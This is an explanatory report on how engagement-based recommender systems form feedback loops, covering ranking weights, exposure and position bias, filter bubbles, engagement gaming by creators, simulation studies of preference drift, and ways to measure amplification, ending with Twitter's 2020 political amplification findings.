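# Feedback loops and engagement gaming in recommender systems

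## How do recommender systems learn from engagement?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or products, for each user. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook feed, the YouTube homepage and Google News as examples. Music services and online shops use the same kind of software to choose the next song or which products to show.

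The first widely used systems date from the late 1990s and compared people's tastes. If Peter liked three films, and most of the others who liked those three also liked *Forrest Gump*, the system recommended *Forrest Gump* to Peter. During the years of the Netflix Prize, a contest that began in 2006, research turned towards predicting as accurately as possible how a user would rate a film (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026, *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*). Most platforms today collect few explicit ratings, so their systems learn mainly from engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares. Engagement-based ranking orders items mainly by the engagement the system predicts they will get.

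Unlike a library catalogue, a recommender system that learns from engagement creates a feedback loop. Its recommendations shape what people do, and it then learns from that behavior to make its next recommendations.

### One turn of the loop

When someone opens a social media app, the platform has only a fraction of a second to choose what to show, too little time to examine every item closely. After moderation has removed items that break the rules, candidate generation, a first step that takes little compute, narrows the pool. On YouTube, this step reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*.

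X (2026), formerly Twitter, describes its own version in the notes to its published code. Some candidates are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from a search across the whole platform. For that search, one neural network turns the user's characteristics and past engagement into a list of numbers, and a second network turns each post into a similar list. The system scores each match with a dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and it retrieves the posts that score highest. The idea is older than neural recommenders. De Pasquale and colleagues write the classic form as s(u, i) = pᵤ · qᵢ, where pᵤ is the user's list and qᵢ is the item's, each typically 20 to 100 numbers long. One of those numbers might track where a film lies between comedy and drama, but nobody assigns it that meaning, because the system finds whatever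 dimensions best fit past behaviour.

A larger model then examines the surviving candidates. It does not estimate how good a post is, or even how much the user would like it overall. It estimates a separate probability for each thing the user might do. X lists fifteen such actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, following its author, muting the author and reporting the post. To rank the candidates the platform has to squeeze these probabilities into one number, and the usual way is a weighted sum:

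score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ × P(user u takes action k on item i)

Here k runs over the actions, and wₖ is the weight the platform chooses for action k. The model learns the probabilities from data.

An invented example shows how the choice of weights can change a ranking. Post A has a like probability of 0.10 and a reply probability of 0.01. Post B has 0.04 for each. If both actions have a weight of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.08, so A ranks first. If the reply weight rises to 10 and the like weight stays at 1, A scores 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 and B scores 0.04 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.44, so B ranks first. B overtakes A once the reply weight passes 2. The model's predictions about this user are the same in both cases, and only the value the platform places on a reply has changed. On real platforms, replies can weigh many times more than likes. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports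 weights of 13.5 for replies and 0.5 for likes in the code that X published in 2023, with the reply weight cut to 5.0 in August 2026.

Weights can also be negative. X gives negative weights to blocking, muting and reporting. If we add to the example a 0.003 probability that the user will report post B, with a weight of −100, B's score drops from 0.44 to 0.14, behind A again. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of X's code, explains that the weights multiply predictions about one particular viewer, not counts of reactions the post has already received. People who read published weights often miss this and think one report cancels a hundred likes. Reports are so rare that without a large weight their probabilities would never affect the order.

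A ranking can use more than engagement predictions. *Recommended Selves* (2026) distinguishes the core ranking, which is the weighted sum above, from the full ranking, which typically adds estimates of whether an item belongs to a category such as clickbait or low-quality news. Most platforms then re-rank the items. X, for example, lowers the score of each additional post by the same author so that one account cannot fill the screen. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) gives a commercial reason to do this: a repetitive feed may hold attention better now but make the platform worse for the user in the long term. By JOPR's count, an X user who opens the app sees 35 posts out of a few thousand candidates.

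As the user scrolls, the platform records who saw each post, in what context, and which of the possible actions followed. These records become training examples. If the model estimated a 4 per cent chance of a reply, but people in similar situations reply 8 per cent of the time, retraining raises the estimate. On X, the user's recent engagement is also an input to the model, so an evening spent on cooking videos can change the next batch of candidates without retraining.

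### Why the logs mislead

Even billions of logged reactions can give a platform a skewed picture of what people want, because people can react only to what the system shows them. De Pasquale and colleagues describe several such distortions, two of which matter most for the feedback loop.

Exposure bias arises because users can engage only with what they were shown. If the log contains no like from a user for a song, the user may dislike the song or may never have come across it, and the log doesn't show which. Without outside correction, the system is therefore better at correcting overestimates than underestimates. Suppose a listener has a 0.10 probability of liking each of two songs, but the model starts with estimates of 0.15 for one and 0.02 for the other. The overrated song gets played, and the listener's reactions bring its estimate down towards 0.10. The underrated song stays off the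 playlist, so nothing this listener does can correct its estimate. Reactions from other listeners may help, or the platform may play the song as an experiment.

Position bias arises because people pay more attention to the items shown first, regardless of their merits. Suppose two posts are equally appealing, and one in ten people who look at either will like it. If 90 per cent of users look at the top slot and 30 per cent look at the tenth, the post in the top slot collects likes from 9 per cent of users and the post in the tenth from 3 per cent. A model trained on these likes without correcting for position will estimate that the first post is three times as appealing, and will put it on top again.

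Both distortions reinforce themselves, since each round of ranking produces the data for the next. They are one source of popularity bias, the tendency to recommend already popular items more than users' interest in them justifies. An item with an early lead gets more exposure and therefore more engagement, which the model treats as evidence of merit. Better prediction would not remove the problem entirely. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that even a perfectly accurate score would concentrate attention at the top of the list, where a tiny difference in score can mean a large difference in audience.

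### From behaviour to belief

The loop described so far runs between a log and a model, but most public worry is about what the recommendations do to people. In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) add the user's mind and describe a loop with three links. What people engage with affects what the system shows them. What it shows them affects what they think, in a broad sense that includes beliefs, tastes and emotions. What they think then affects what they engage with.

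Suppose someone has mild doubts about a plan to build flats nearby. She lingers on a post attacking the plan, and the system shows her more like it. After some weeks, her doubts have hardened. She now skips posts that defend the plan and follows two accounts that oppose it, so the next round of data is more one-sided than the last. This sequence is plausible, but any step could fail. She might read the posts and remain unmoved, or click on the other side's arguments because they annoy her.

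The algorithm determines only the link from engagement to what appears on the screen. The other two links depend on human psychology and the rest of a person's life, so they are much harder for a platform's engineers to change. Stray and colleagues expect the loop to reach some equilibrium, because people have limited hours and also listen to friends and family, and because the re-ranking step may cap how uniform a feed can become. Where that equilibrium lies and how many cycles it takes to reach it are open empirical questions. In 2023 they judged that each link probably exists, often with small effects that depend on the setting, but they knew of no study that had measured all three consistently among real users of a recommender system.

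They also argue that the phenomenon is of interest only if people's views change. That condition seems right for concerns about persuasion but too strict for the subject as a whole. If exposure bias keeps a music service from recommending a new singer, the singer loses an audience even if no listener's taste changes.

Creators, meaning anyone who supplies the items, are also part of the loop. They watch what the system distributes and adjust what they make. De Pasquale and colleagues model users, recommender and creators as one coupled system, in which each reacts to the others' output. When emotional or sensational formats earn more engagement, creators make more of them, which changes the pool of items the system can recommend. A user's feed can therefore change even if that user's behaviour and the ranking formula stay the same.

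### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and rabbit holes

Three popular metaphors describe what the loop might do to people, and all three are older than most of the research on them. Stray and colleagues credit the legal scholar Cass Sunstein with popularising "echo chamber" as a term for the internet in 2001, and the activist Eli Pariser with popularising "filter bubble" in 2011. "Rabbit hole", from *Alice in Wonderland*, has been used since at least the mid-1990s, at first for investigations people pursued online by themselves.

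In this report, a filter bubble is a narrowing of what a user is shown, caused by the recommender. An echo chamber is the reinforcement of a user's interests or opinions by repeated exposure to similar material, whoever selects it, so a circle of like-minded friends can produce one without any software. A rabbit hole is a sequence of recommendations that becomes less varied and leads a user to steadily more extreme material. A feed that shows only chess openings is narrow, but it isn't a rabbit hole because the material doesn't become more extreme.

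Researchers have not used the term "filter bubble" consistently. Among the definitions that Stray and colleagues collected, one describes a group of people who choose to talk mostly to each other, which could happen without a recommender. Another describes a decline over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations, which requires a recommender.

Albert, Leysen and colleagues, in *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (2026), looked at what empirical studies actually measure when they use the phrase. They found 116 relevant papers published between 2011 and 2024 and analysed 40 of them closely, choosing each batch to cover kinds of study that the earlier ones had missed. That method is good for finding out what varieties exist and cannot reveal how common each one is. Three patterns, which they call archetypes, kept recurring:

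| Archetype | Where researchers look for the bubble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic exposure | In the recommendations themselves | Michiels and colleagues measured the topical and political diversity of recommendations on two news websites |
| User-behaviour narrowing | In what people click on or consume | Anwar and colleagues modelled how varied users' consumption remains as the loop repeats |
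| Preference reinforcement | In what people want or believe | Gausen and colleagues modelled users' preferences under four ranking algorithms |

A person's recommendations can easily narrow without her reading or preferences narrowing too. For example, a news app might gradually show a reader more sport until politics makes up a tenth of her feed. If she opens every political story and ignores most of the football, her reading stays fairly balanced, and a survey might find her interests unchanged. A study of her recommendations would report a filter bubble, while a study of her reading might not and a study of her preferences would not. All three would be correct, so contradictory headlines about filter bubbles need not reflect a disagreement about facts.

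Preference reinforcement also overlaps with the echo chamber, since in both cases a person's existing leanings grow stronger. Albert and colleagues separate them by cause, attributing the echo chamber mainly to the user's own choices and the preference-reinforcement bubble mainly to the recommender. These causes are hard to separate in data from a running platform, because the recommender learned its behaviour from the user's choices.

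### Drift and gaming

Drift is a gradual change in recommendations, tastes or content that the loop produces without anyone intending it. For example, a feed can become angrier month by month even if the engineers who weight replies at 10 only want livelier conversation and the people who reply to an infuriating post only want to correct it.

Engagement gaming means deliberately making content or producing signals to score well on the platform's measures, whatever the value to users. For example, post A trailed post B by 0.20 to 0.44 once replies counted ten times as much as likes. If its author adds the line "Agree or disagree? Tell me below." and this lifts the reply probability from 0.01 to 0.04, the post scores 0.50 and takes the lead, though it is no more informative or amusing than before. Published weights make such tricks easier to plan, a risk that the Knight First Amendment Institute's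 *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* raised after the 2023 release. In *X AI Algorithm Update*, a reading of the public code in late 2026, the commentator Mick reports that X now labels posts that push people to reply and, according to its documentation, will not count predicted replies to such posts in the ranking. Mick could not confirm that this countermeasure was fully switched on.

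A cruder method is to fake engagement with clicks, plays, ratings or follows that do not come from real interest. De Pasquale and colleagues connect this directly to the feedback loop, since a system that promotes whatever gets engagement early gives people a reason to buy engagement from click farms, which sell it in bulk.

People can also steer a recommender deliberately to benefit others. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, proposes that listeners on a music platform coordinate their behaviour so that the recommender gives emerging artists a fairer share of attention. These listeners would be shaping the training data on purpose, as a click farm does, but to correct an unintended popularity bias.

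## What do models predict when the feedback loop keeps running?

Ideally, researchers would track the same people's feeds and tastes for years to see where the loop leads. Platforms rarely give outsiders that access, so most claims about the long run rest on models. A modeller sets one rule for how the recommender chooses and another for how people react, then runs them for many rounds, with each rule's output becoming the other's input.

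De Pasquale and colleagues work through a very small example. A user's opinion x on some topic lies between 0 and 1. The system shows content at 1 if x is above 0.5 and content at 0 otherwise, because the model assumes that people engage with what they agree with. Each showing then moves the opinion a fraction α of the way towards the content, whose stance is rₜ:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)xₜ + αrₜ

If α is 0.1, two people whose opinions start at 0.52 and 0.48 reach about 0.83 and 0.17 after ten showings, and about 0.98 and 0.02 after thirty. If a fifth of the items are random, opinions hover around 0.9 or 0.1 instead of approaching 1 or 0. De Pasquale and colleagues concede that real people also engage with posts that offend them, which this model does not account for.

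### When exposure changes interest

In the DeepMind paper *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) treat the problem more generally. They represent a user's interest in an item as a number, μ, which is positive if she likes the item and negative if she doesn't. An item can also be a whole category, such as football. Each time the system shows the item, her interest may change, and the change can depend on her current interest, on whether she clicked and on chance.

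In their terms, interest is degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. Under weak degeneracy, it eventually passes any given distance but may come back in between. Under strong degeneracy, it eventually stays beyond any given distance. Formally, with probability 1, the distance between μₜ and μ₀ has an infinite limit superior in the weak case and tends to infinity in the strong case.

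Two theorems cover the case where the system shows the same item forever, which isolates the echo chamber from the effect of the recommender's choices. Given a technical continuity condition, weak degeneracy occurs if there is a threshold at or above which interest always has some chance of rising at the next showing, and at or below which it always has some chance of falling. Strong degeneracy has stricter conditions: no single showing can move interest by more than a fixed amount, and once interest is far enough from the middle, the average step must point further outwards and exceed some minimum size.

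The conditions for weak degeneracy are very easy to meet. An interest that moved one step up or down with each toss of a fair coin would meet them, even though nothing in that process reinforces the interest. Strong degeneracy is therefore the worrying result, and it depends on the outward push, which is an assumption about people.

A linear version shows how much depends on that push. Suppose each showing multiplies interest by 1 + k:

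interest(t+1) = (1 + k) × interest(t)

Jiang and colleagues turn interest into a click probability in their simulations with the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−interest)), so an interest of 0 means a 50% chance of a click. The table uses the same curve for two items that the user is nearly indifferent to at first, and adds a case with a negative k for comparison.

| Showings | Start +0.2, k = 0.05 | Start −0.2, k = 0.05 | Start +0.2, k = −0.05 |
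|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 58% | 42% | 53% |
| 25 | 66% | 34% | 51% |
| 50 | 91% | 9% | 50% |

With k at 0.05, a gap of ten percentage points grows to more than eighty. With k at −0.05, the user gradually tires of the item she liked, and her interest stabilizes. Jiang and colleagues show that for any k between −2 and 0, interest stays bounded however the system selects items. Ranking formulas don't set k, which describes how a particular person responds to a particular kind of material.

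### Why accurate prediction speeds up the drift

If k is positive, the recommender still controls how fast interest changes, because in this model interest changes only when the system shows the item. In practice a platform would stop showing the disliked item long before the fiftieth time and show the favourites instead, so the user's opinion of the disliked item would stay the same.

Jiang and colleagues argue that a perfectly accurate recommender that always serves its top items will usually cause the fastest degeneration. They assume that the items whose appeal to a user grows fastest eventually rise to the top of her list. From then on, a perfectly accurate system shows her only those items. A less accurate system also shows her some items that she ignores, which slows the process.

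They tested this by simulating a user who was shown five of 100 items per round. Each click, or lack of one, changed the user's interest in an item by that item's own step size, which was at most 0.01 in either direction. Over 5,000 rounds, degeneration was fastest under a recommender that picked items directly by step size. An "oracle" that knew the user's current interests was second, followed by Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard learning algorithms that balance proven items against untested ones. Random selection was slowest but did not stop the drift. Under every other method, both the items served and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five.

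Exploration, or deliberately showing items whose appeal to the user is uncertain, can either speed up or slow degeneration. The oracle tends to keep serving the five items the user liked best at the start, though her interest in other items might have grown faster. When Jiang and colleagues added a little random noise to the oracle's scores, it began serving some of those items, and degeneration sped up. With more noise, it wasted more showings, and degeneration slowed again.

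Adding new items can prevent degeneration, because the theorems apply only to items that the system keeps showing indefinitely. With a fixed catalogue, the system must keep repeating some items. If new items arrive at a steady rate, it can cap how often each user sees any one item. A service that shows five items per round with a cap of 50 showings needs one new item every ten rounds. New items help only if the recommender shows them. In simulations where the pool grew from 100 items to about 50,000 over 10,000 rounds, degeneration stopped under random selection, UCB and Thompson sampling, but continued under the oracle, which seldom ranks a new item above an established favourite.

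The remedy looks weaker if people become attached to categories instead of single items. A video platform gets new football clips every minute but rarely gets a new subject. A cap on each clip would do little for someone whose interest in football grows with every clip.

### A recommender with no resting point

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues at Harvard and Facebook object that the model by Jiang and colleagues leaves out the core of a real recommender. In that model, a user's reaction to one boxing video carries no information about their reaction to the next, and the theorems assume that the item keeps appearing.

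Kalimeris and colleagues use matrix factorization, the classic method of scoring items by dot product. The S-shaped curve turns the score s into a predicted probability that the user will like the item. The system then draws an item at random, with probability proportional to e^(βs). When β is high, it almost always picks one of the top-scoring items, while lower values spread the choice more evenly. After each reaction, the system adjusts the user's numbers to reduce its prediction error.

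On the user's side, a drift function describes how far her real liking departs from the prediction:

r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

The function r(s) is zero at a score of zero, peaks at a score of about 0.7 and then fades, because people with firm opinions hardly change their minds. In the model, the true probability is the prediction plus the product of r(s), a sensitivity γ and a factor that keeps the result between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.5 and a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the true chance is 79%. At a score of −0.5, it predicts 38% and the true chance is 21%.

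The central proof concerns fixed points, which are states where the system would, on average, stop changing the user's numbers. If the items vary along every dimension, the only fixed point is where all the user's numbers are zero and the system predicts 50% for everything. This point is unstable, because even a slight initial preference makes the vector of the user's numbers, u, grow longer at every step. The average update adds to u a sum of item vectors x, each multiplied by its own score u·x and by a positive constant. The dot product of that sum with u is a weighted sum of the squares (u·x)², which is positive, so the update always points partly in the direction of u and makes it longer.

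The proof doesn't establish how fast this happens, and since the drift function almost vanishes at high scores, the growth could become extremely slow. A deeper problem is how the model defines the user. Her true liking is always a set amount ahead of the prediction, however well the system has learned, so the definition guarantees that the system never catches up. It also excludes a user whose taste shifts and then stops shifting.

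Their simulations also suggested that rare material could reach a receptive user through ordinary items with similar features. Even when problematic items made up only 0.1% of the catalogue, a user whose initial tastes leaned towards them became steadily more likely to be shown them.

Kalimeris and colleagues then ran a field experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They used a classifier that estimates whether a video contains borderline nudity, which is mild enough to be allowed under Facebook's rules. They selected users for whom these videos made up, on average, more than 25% of what they saw over a week. For three weeks, the system multiplied the scores of borderline videos by 0.1 for about 37,000 of these users, while a control group of the same size kept the normal ranking. Both groups began with about the same exposure, but the treated group saw progressively less of this material.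 The treated group's total interactions, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%.

This result is useful because it means the normal ranking was showing these users more borderline video than was good even for engagement. It is weaker evidence for the theory, because the experiment changed exposure and counted interactions but did not measure whether the users' tastes had drifted beforehand or recovered afterwards. People may also be less willing to publicly like or comment on a suggestive video than on whatever replaced it. The "up to 2%" figure is also the top of a range, for a group chosen for its unusually high exposure.

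### Narrowing without any change of taste

Other models hold people's preferences fixed and let only the data change. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users who each chose one item per round, with ten new items arriving every round. Users had a good but imperfect estimate of how much they would enjoy each item. They multiplied this estimate by n^(−0.8), where n is the item's position in the list, and chose the item with the highest result. The tenth item needed an estimate more than six times as high as the first item's to be chosen over it.

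The researchers measured homogenization, meaning that users' behaviour becomes more alike, by pairing each user with the one the algorithm considered most similar. They then divided the number of items both had consumed by the number that at least one of them had consumed. Two people who each consumed 20 items and share five score 5/35, or 0.14. Some overlap is healthy, since people with similar tastes should like similar things, so the researchers compared the results with those of an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true preferences.

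When the algorithms learned from the data only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the effect then faded. When the algorithms retrained every round on behaviour they had shaped, the excess similarity kept growing, with no matching gain in enjoyment. This held for recommendations based on popularity, item attributes, social ties and matrix factorization. The users who got the least enjoyment, relative to the ideal, tended to be those whose behaviour had converged most.

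How far to trust this result depends on how users are paired for comparison. Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, rebuilt the simulation from its published description, ran 400 trials and found a similar pattern. But Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, report that the same research group changed one line of code to pair users by their true preferences instead of by the algorithm's current estimate of them. Matrix factorization and attribute-based recommendation then made users less alike than the ideal recommender did. Both ways of pairing are reasonable. Chaney and colleagues had also paired users at random, and every algorithm except random recommendation still made them too similar, so the finding for the whole population seems more robust than the finding for like-minded neighbours.

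Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started with about a million real film ratings by 6,040 users of the MovieLens website. In each of 20 rounds, they trained an algorithm, produced recommendations, had simulated users accept some of them and added the results to the data. With all three algorithms they tried, the average popularity of the recommended films rose over the rounds, and the recommendations covered less and less of the catalogue.

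Popularity bias grows for as long as the recommended films are more popular, on average, than the films already in the log. Suppose a log holds 1,000 ratings of films whose average popularity is 100, and the recommended films average 120. If users accept 100 recommendations, the log's average rises to 101.8, and the next round starts from that higher average.

Men had supplied three quarters of the ratings. Over the rounds, women's recorded genre preferences moved towards those of the whole population, which men dominated, and women's profiles moved further from their starting point than men's did. Mansoury and colleagues stress that only the recorded preferences changed. The simulated users had no inner tastes and accepted films purely according to rank. In the simulation, a woman who disliked war films would accept one at the top of the list as readily as anyone else. Real users can scroll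 past such a film, which would weaken the effect. Because of position bias, though, they would not always do so.

### The diversity paradox

A recommender can make people more alike while broadening what each of them consumes. For example, suppose ten customers each plan to buy a different product. If a shop recommends the same additional bestseller to all of them and they all buy it, each customer buys two products instead of one, but half of all sales go to a single product. Researchers call this rise in individual diversity and fall in collective diversity the diversity paradox. Studies of real customers disagree about how general it is.

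In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used purchase records from 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 users of the music service Last.fm to simulate two years of activity with eight recommenders, retrained monthly. The main parameter was the adoption rate, the probability that a user picked from the recommender's list of 20 items. Otherwise, the user chose independently from a set of 40% generally popular items, 40% personal favourites and 20% unfamiliar items.

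They measure diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a person spreads consumption evenly over the items she uses and approaches 1 when a few items dominate. A listener who plays four artists three times each scores 0, while one who plays one artist nine times and three others once each scores 0.5.

At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who followed recommendations more often had clearly more diverse individual listening. On Amazon, the gain was small and differed between recommenders. Collective diversity on Amazon generally fell as adoption rose. The most extreme case was a recommender called SpectralCF, where the Gini coefficient for all purchases together rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. Three of the recommenders more than doubled the overlap between customers' purchases. On Last.fm, where listeners had thousands of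 artists to choose from, overlap rose by 15% at most.

An earlier version of the work, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), concluded from Amazon data that the loop increases individual diversity. In the 2026 paper, Barlacchi and colleagues call that apparent gain illusory. With the adoption rate held fixed, individual diversity fell month after month on both datasets and under every recommender.

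That goes too far, because the decline appeared at every adoption rate, including zero, where no simulated user followed a recommendation. Recommendations can't cause it there. One likely cause is the rule for independent choice, under which simulated users keep returning to bestsellers and old favourites. The measure may also contribute, because it counts a person's whole history. Take a listener who every month plays her favourite artist nine times and three new artists once each. Her score is 0.5 after one month, 0.61 after two and 0.72 after a year, although her habits have not changed.

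A better way to judge a recommender's effect is to compare its users with otherwise identical users who ignore it, and the gain on Last.fm still appears in that comparison. The gain may be less impressive than it sounds, because under SpectralCF, Last.fm listeners mostly redistributed their plays among artists they already knew and discovered few new ones.

### How much the assumptions decide

In several of these models, the outcome depends mostly on the assumed rule for human behaviour. Jiang and colleagues found that even random recommendations lead to degeneration if exposure reinforces interest. The central assumption of *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) is biased assimilation, in which people interpret what they see in line with what they already believe. The paper describes a similar result by Hązła and colleagues under this assumption, that a population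 almost surely polarizes in the long run even if everyone receives the same randomly chosen content.

 The recommender can hurry such a process along or slow it down, but it isn't needed to start it.

Newer models often reflect the same kind of choice. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025), for instance, gives its simulated users a confirmation-bias setting that directly raises the chance of a positive reaction to material they already favour. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that modellers can take such rules from existing research on opinions and psychology or learn them from data.

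Psychology offers some support for reinforcement. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) cites research on advertising and audiovisual content in which each additional exposure raised liking by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The gain was only 0.03 points when the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. Even the larger gain can't continue for long, since thirty exposures at that rate would take someone from the bottom of the scale to the top. The paper also covers hedonic adaptation, the tendency of pleasure to fade back towards a baseline, which would correspond to a negative k in the linear model. People probably show both effects, for different material and at different times.

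An unrealistic model can still be informative. Winecoff and colleagues point to the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which doesn't resemble any real city but shows that one simple preference about neighbours is enough to divide a town. Similarly, the recommender models show that reinforcement plus accurate targeting can be enough to produce extreme tastes, and that repeated retraining can be enough to concentrate attention even if tastes never change. The models don't show how often either outcome occurs in practice.

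That requires measurements from the thing the model represents. Winecoff and colleagues contrast Schelling's approach with a working hydraulic model of San Francisco Bay, which the US Army Corps of Engineers built in the 1950s to test a proposed dam and calibrated with readings from the bay. Some of the recommender simulations are partly calibrated in this way. Chaney and colleagues used observed click rates to set how strongly list position affects users' choices, and Barlacchi and colleagues estimated each user's interest in new items from real logs. None of the simulation studies measured how far a recommendation shifts a real person's taste.

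## How can the effects of the loop be measured?

To check a simulated feedback loop against a real one, researchers need a number that describes a feed or an audience. They also need a comparison that shows what that number would have been under a different ranking, which is usually the harder part.

### Four measures

Diversity within a list is the average difference between pairs of items in it. In the simplest version, a pair scores 1 if its items are in different categories and 0 if they are in the same one. A feed of five videos contains ten pairs. If four videos are about football and one is about politics, four of the ten pairs differ, so the diversity is 0.4. The score depends on the choice of categories, and a researcher who gave each football league its own category could get a much higher score for the same feed. Stray and colleagues also distinguish diversity from slant, the average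 political position of the items, which can move to the right while the feed stays just as varied.

The Gini coefficient can measure how concentrated a whole audience's attention is, as well as one listener's. Four songs with 9, 1, 1 and 1 plays again give a coefficient of 0.5, but if the catalogue also holds four songs that nobody played, it rises to 0.75. Researchers who leave out unplayed items, which popularity bias produces, will therefore underestimate the concentration.

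One way to measure similarity between users is the overlap in the items two people consumed, which Chaney and colleagues used in their simulation. Researchers can also compute this score for the items the system showed people. In both cases, the score means little without a baseline.

Amplification has a comparison built in. It sets a personalized feed against a chronological feed, which contains posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first, without any predictions about engagement:

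amplification = (share of users reached under personalized ranking ÷ share reached under a chronological feed) − 1

Suppose 40,000 users have a personalized feed and 10,000 have a chronological one. A political party's posts reach 3,000 people with the personalized feed, or 7.5%, and 500 with the chronological feed, or 5%. The amplification is 7.5 ÷ 5 − 1 = 0.5, or 50%. Someone who saw one of the party's posts counts the same as someone who saw thirty. Amplification can be positive without favouritism. If personalized ranking makes people open the app more often, they see more of everything and amplification rises for most accounts, so differences between accounts are more informative than the level for any one account.

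### Studying a feed from outside

An audit is a study of a platform's recommendations by outsiders, who use test accounts or data from volunteers. In an automated audit, a program runs many accounts that differ in only one respect, such as which videos they watch to the end. If their feeds diverge more than chance would explain, that difference in behaviour is the cause. Test accounts are therefore good for studying how engagement affects recommendations, and large studies of YouTube and TikTok have used them this way.

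The main weakness of using bots is that they follow a script. A person may get bored after one conspiracy video, but a bot programmed to watch every conspiracy video will keep watching. Stray and colleagues warn that studies using bots that choose by a fixed rule, or at random, can greatly overstate how much extreme material a recommender shows to real people. Bots also have no beliefs, so these studies can't show whether a feed changes people's minds.

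Even a striking result is hard to interpret without a second account for comparison. In *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account*, Harrison Dupré (2026) searched for words such as "synagogue" and "rabbi" on a new account. She tapped on some of the antisemitic posts in the results and scrolled through accounts that shared them, but didn't like or follow anything. Within 20 minutes, antisemitic conspiracy theories had reached her home feed. Her test is good evidence that Instagram can show this material to a new user very quickly, but it can't separate the effect of the searches from the effect of the taps. Separating them would require another account that ran the same searches and tapped on nothing.

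In data donation, users download their own history from a platform and give it to researchers, which avoids artificial behaviour. Volunteers may differ from other users, though. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, also describes the process as fragmented and largely retrospective. If the download lists what users watched but not what they scrolled past, researchers face the same exposure bias as the platform. Even a complete history only records what happened. If a woman starts watching diet videos and her feed fills with them, researchers can't tell from her history how many she would have looked for anyway.

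A browser extension can record everything that appears on the page, including the posts a volunteer ignores. It can also rearrange the page before the volunteer sees it, so researchers can randomly assign people to different rankings without the platform's help. But an extension in a desktop browser misses whatever people do in phone apps, and it can only reorder posts that the platform has already sent, so it can't restore posts, such as local news, that candidate generation left out.

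Stray and colleagues sketch how an extension could help to test the whole loop on a video platform that researchers suspect of pushing users towards violent extremism. The researchers would first build a classifier that rates how extreme each video is. They would then measure three things:

- engagement, as the probability that a user watches at least two minutes of a recommended video, given its position and extremity
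- exposure, as the average extremity of the recommendations
- belief, with a survey scale of sympathy for violent radicalization

In one experiment, the extension would engage with extreme videos in the background, more than the user does, to see how the recommendations change. In another, researchers would add videos to people's feeds and repeat the survey. Because every experiment would use the same measures, the results could be combined, unlike those of past studies. The ethical problem is serious because, if the suspicion is correct, the study would make some volunteers more sympathetic to violence.

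### Experiments inside the platform

A platform can randomly assign its own users to different rankings, on phones as well as computers, without recruiting volunteers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from the ranking or from chance. Companies routinely run these trials, called A/B tests, but outsiders rarely see the results.

Outside researchers who take part in a trial still depend on the company to keep the comparison stable. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* criticizes a trial on Facebook around the 2020 US election because its published conclusions did not account for temporary emergency changes the company made to its ranking. If the normal feed changes during a trial, researchers end up comparing the alternative feed with an unusual one.

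Averages can also hide harm to a few people. Suppose a new ranking moves one user in a thousand by three points on a seven-point scale and leaves everyone else unchanged. The average moves by 0.003 points, which an ordinary trial would not detect. Stray and colleagues raise this possibility and also suggest that opinions may change only after long exposure to recurring themes.

To measure slow effects, a platform can keep a small random group of users on an old version of the system for years as a control. But users who dislike the old version may leave, and those who stay are then no longer typical.

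### Twitter's control group

Twitter, now X, introduced personalized ranking in 2016 and left a random 1% of accounts on the chronological feed. It also randomly assigned some new accounts to this group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared the group with a random 4% of accounts that had the personalized feed. X has since changed its ranking, so the results apply to Twitter as it was in 2020.

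"Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter" identified 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in seven countries and measured the reach of their posts from 1 April to 15 August 2020. A post counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. For each day, the study counted the users in each experimental group who had seen at least one post by a given party's legislators.

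Personalized ranking increased the reach of every major party in the study, in some cases by more than 200%, which means more than three times the audience. In six countries, it amplified the largest mainstream party on the right significantly more than its counterpart on the left. The table gives figures for Canada and the United Kingdom, where the effect was strongest.

| Country | Mainstream left | Mainstream right | More amplified |
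|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Liberals, 43% | Conservatives, 167% | Right |
| United Kingdom | Labour, 112% | Conservatives, 176% | Right |
| United States | Democrats | Republicans | Right |
| Japan | Constitutional Democrats | Liberal Democrats | Right |
| France | Socialists | Republicans | Right |
| Spain | Socialists | People's Party | Right |
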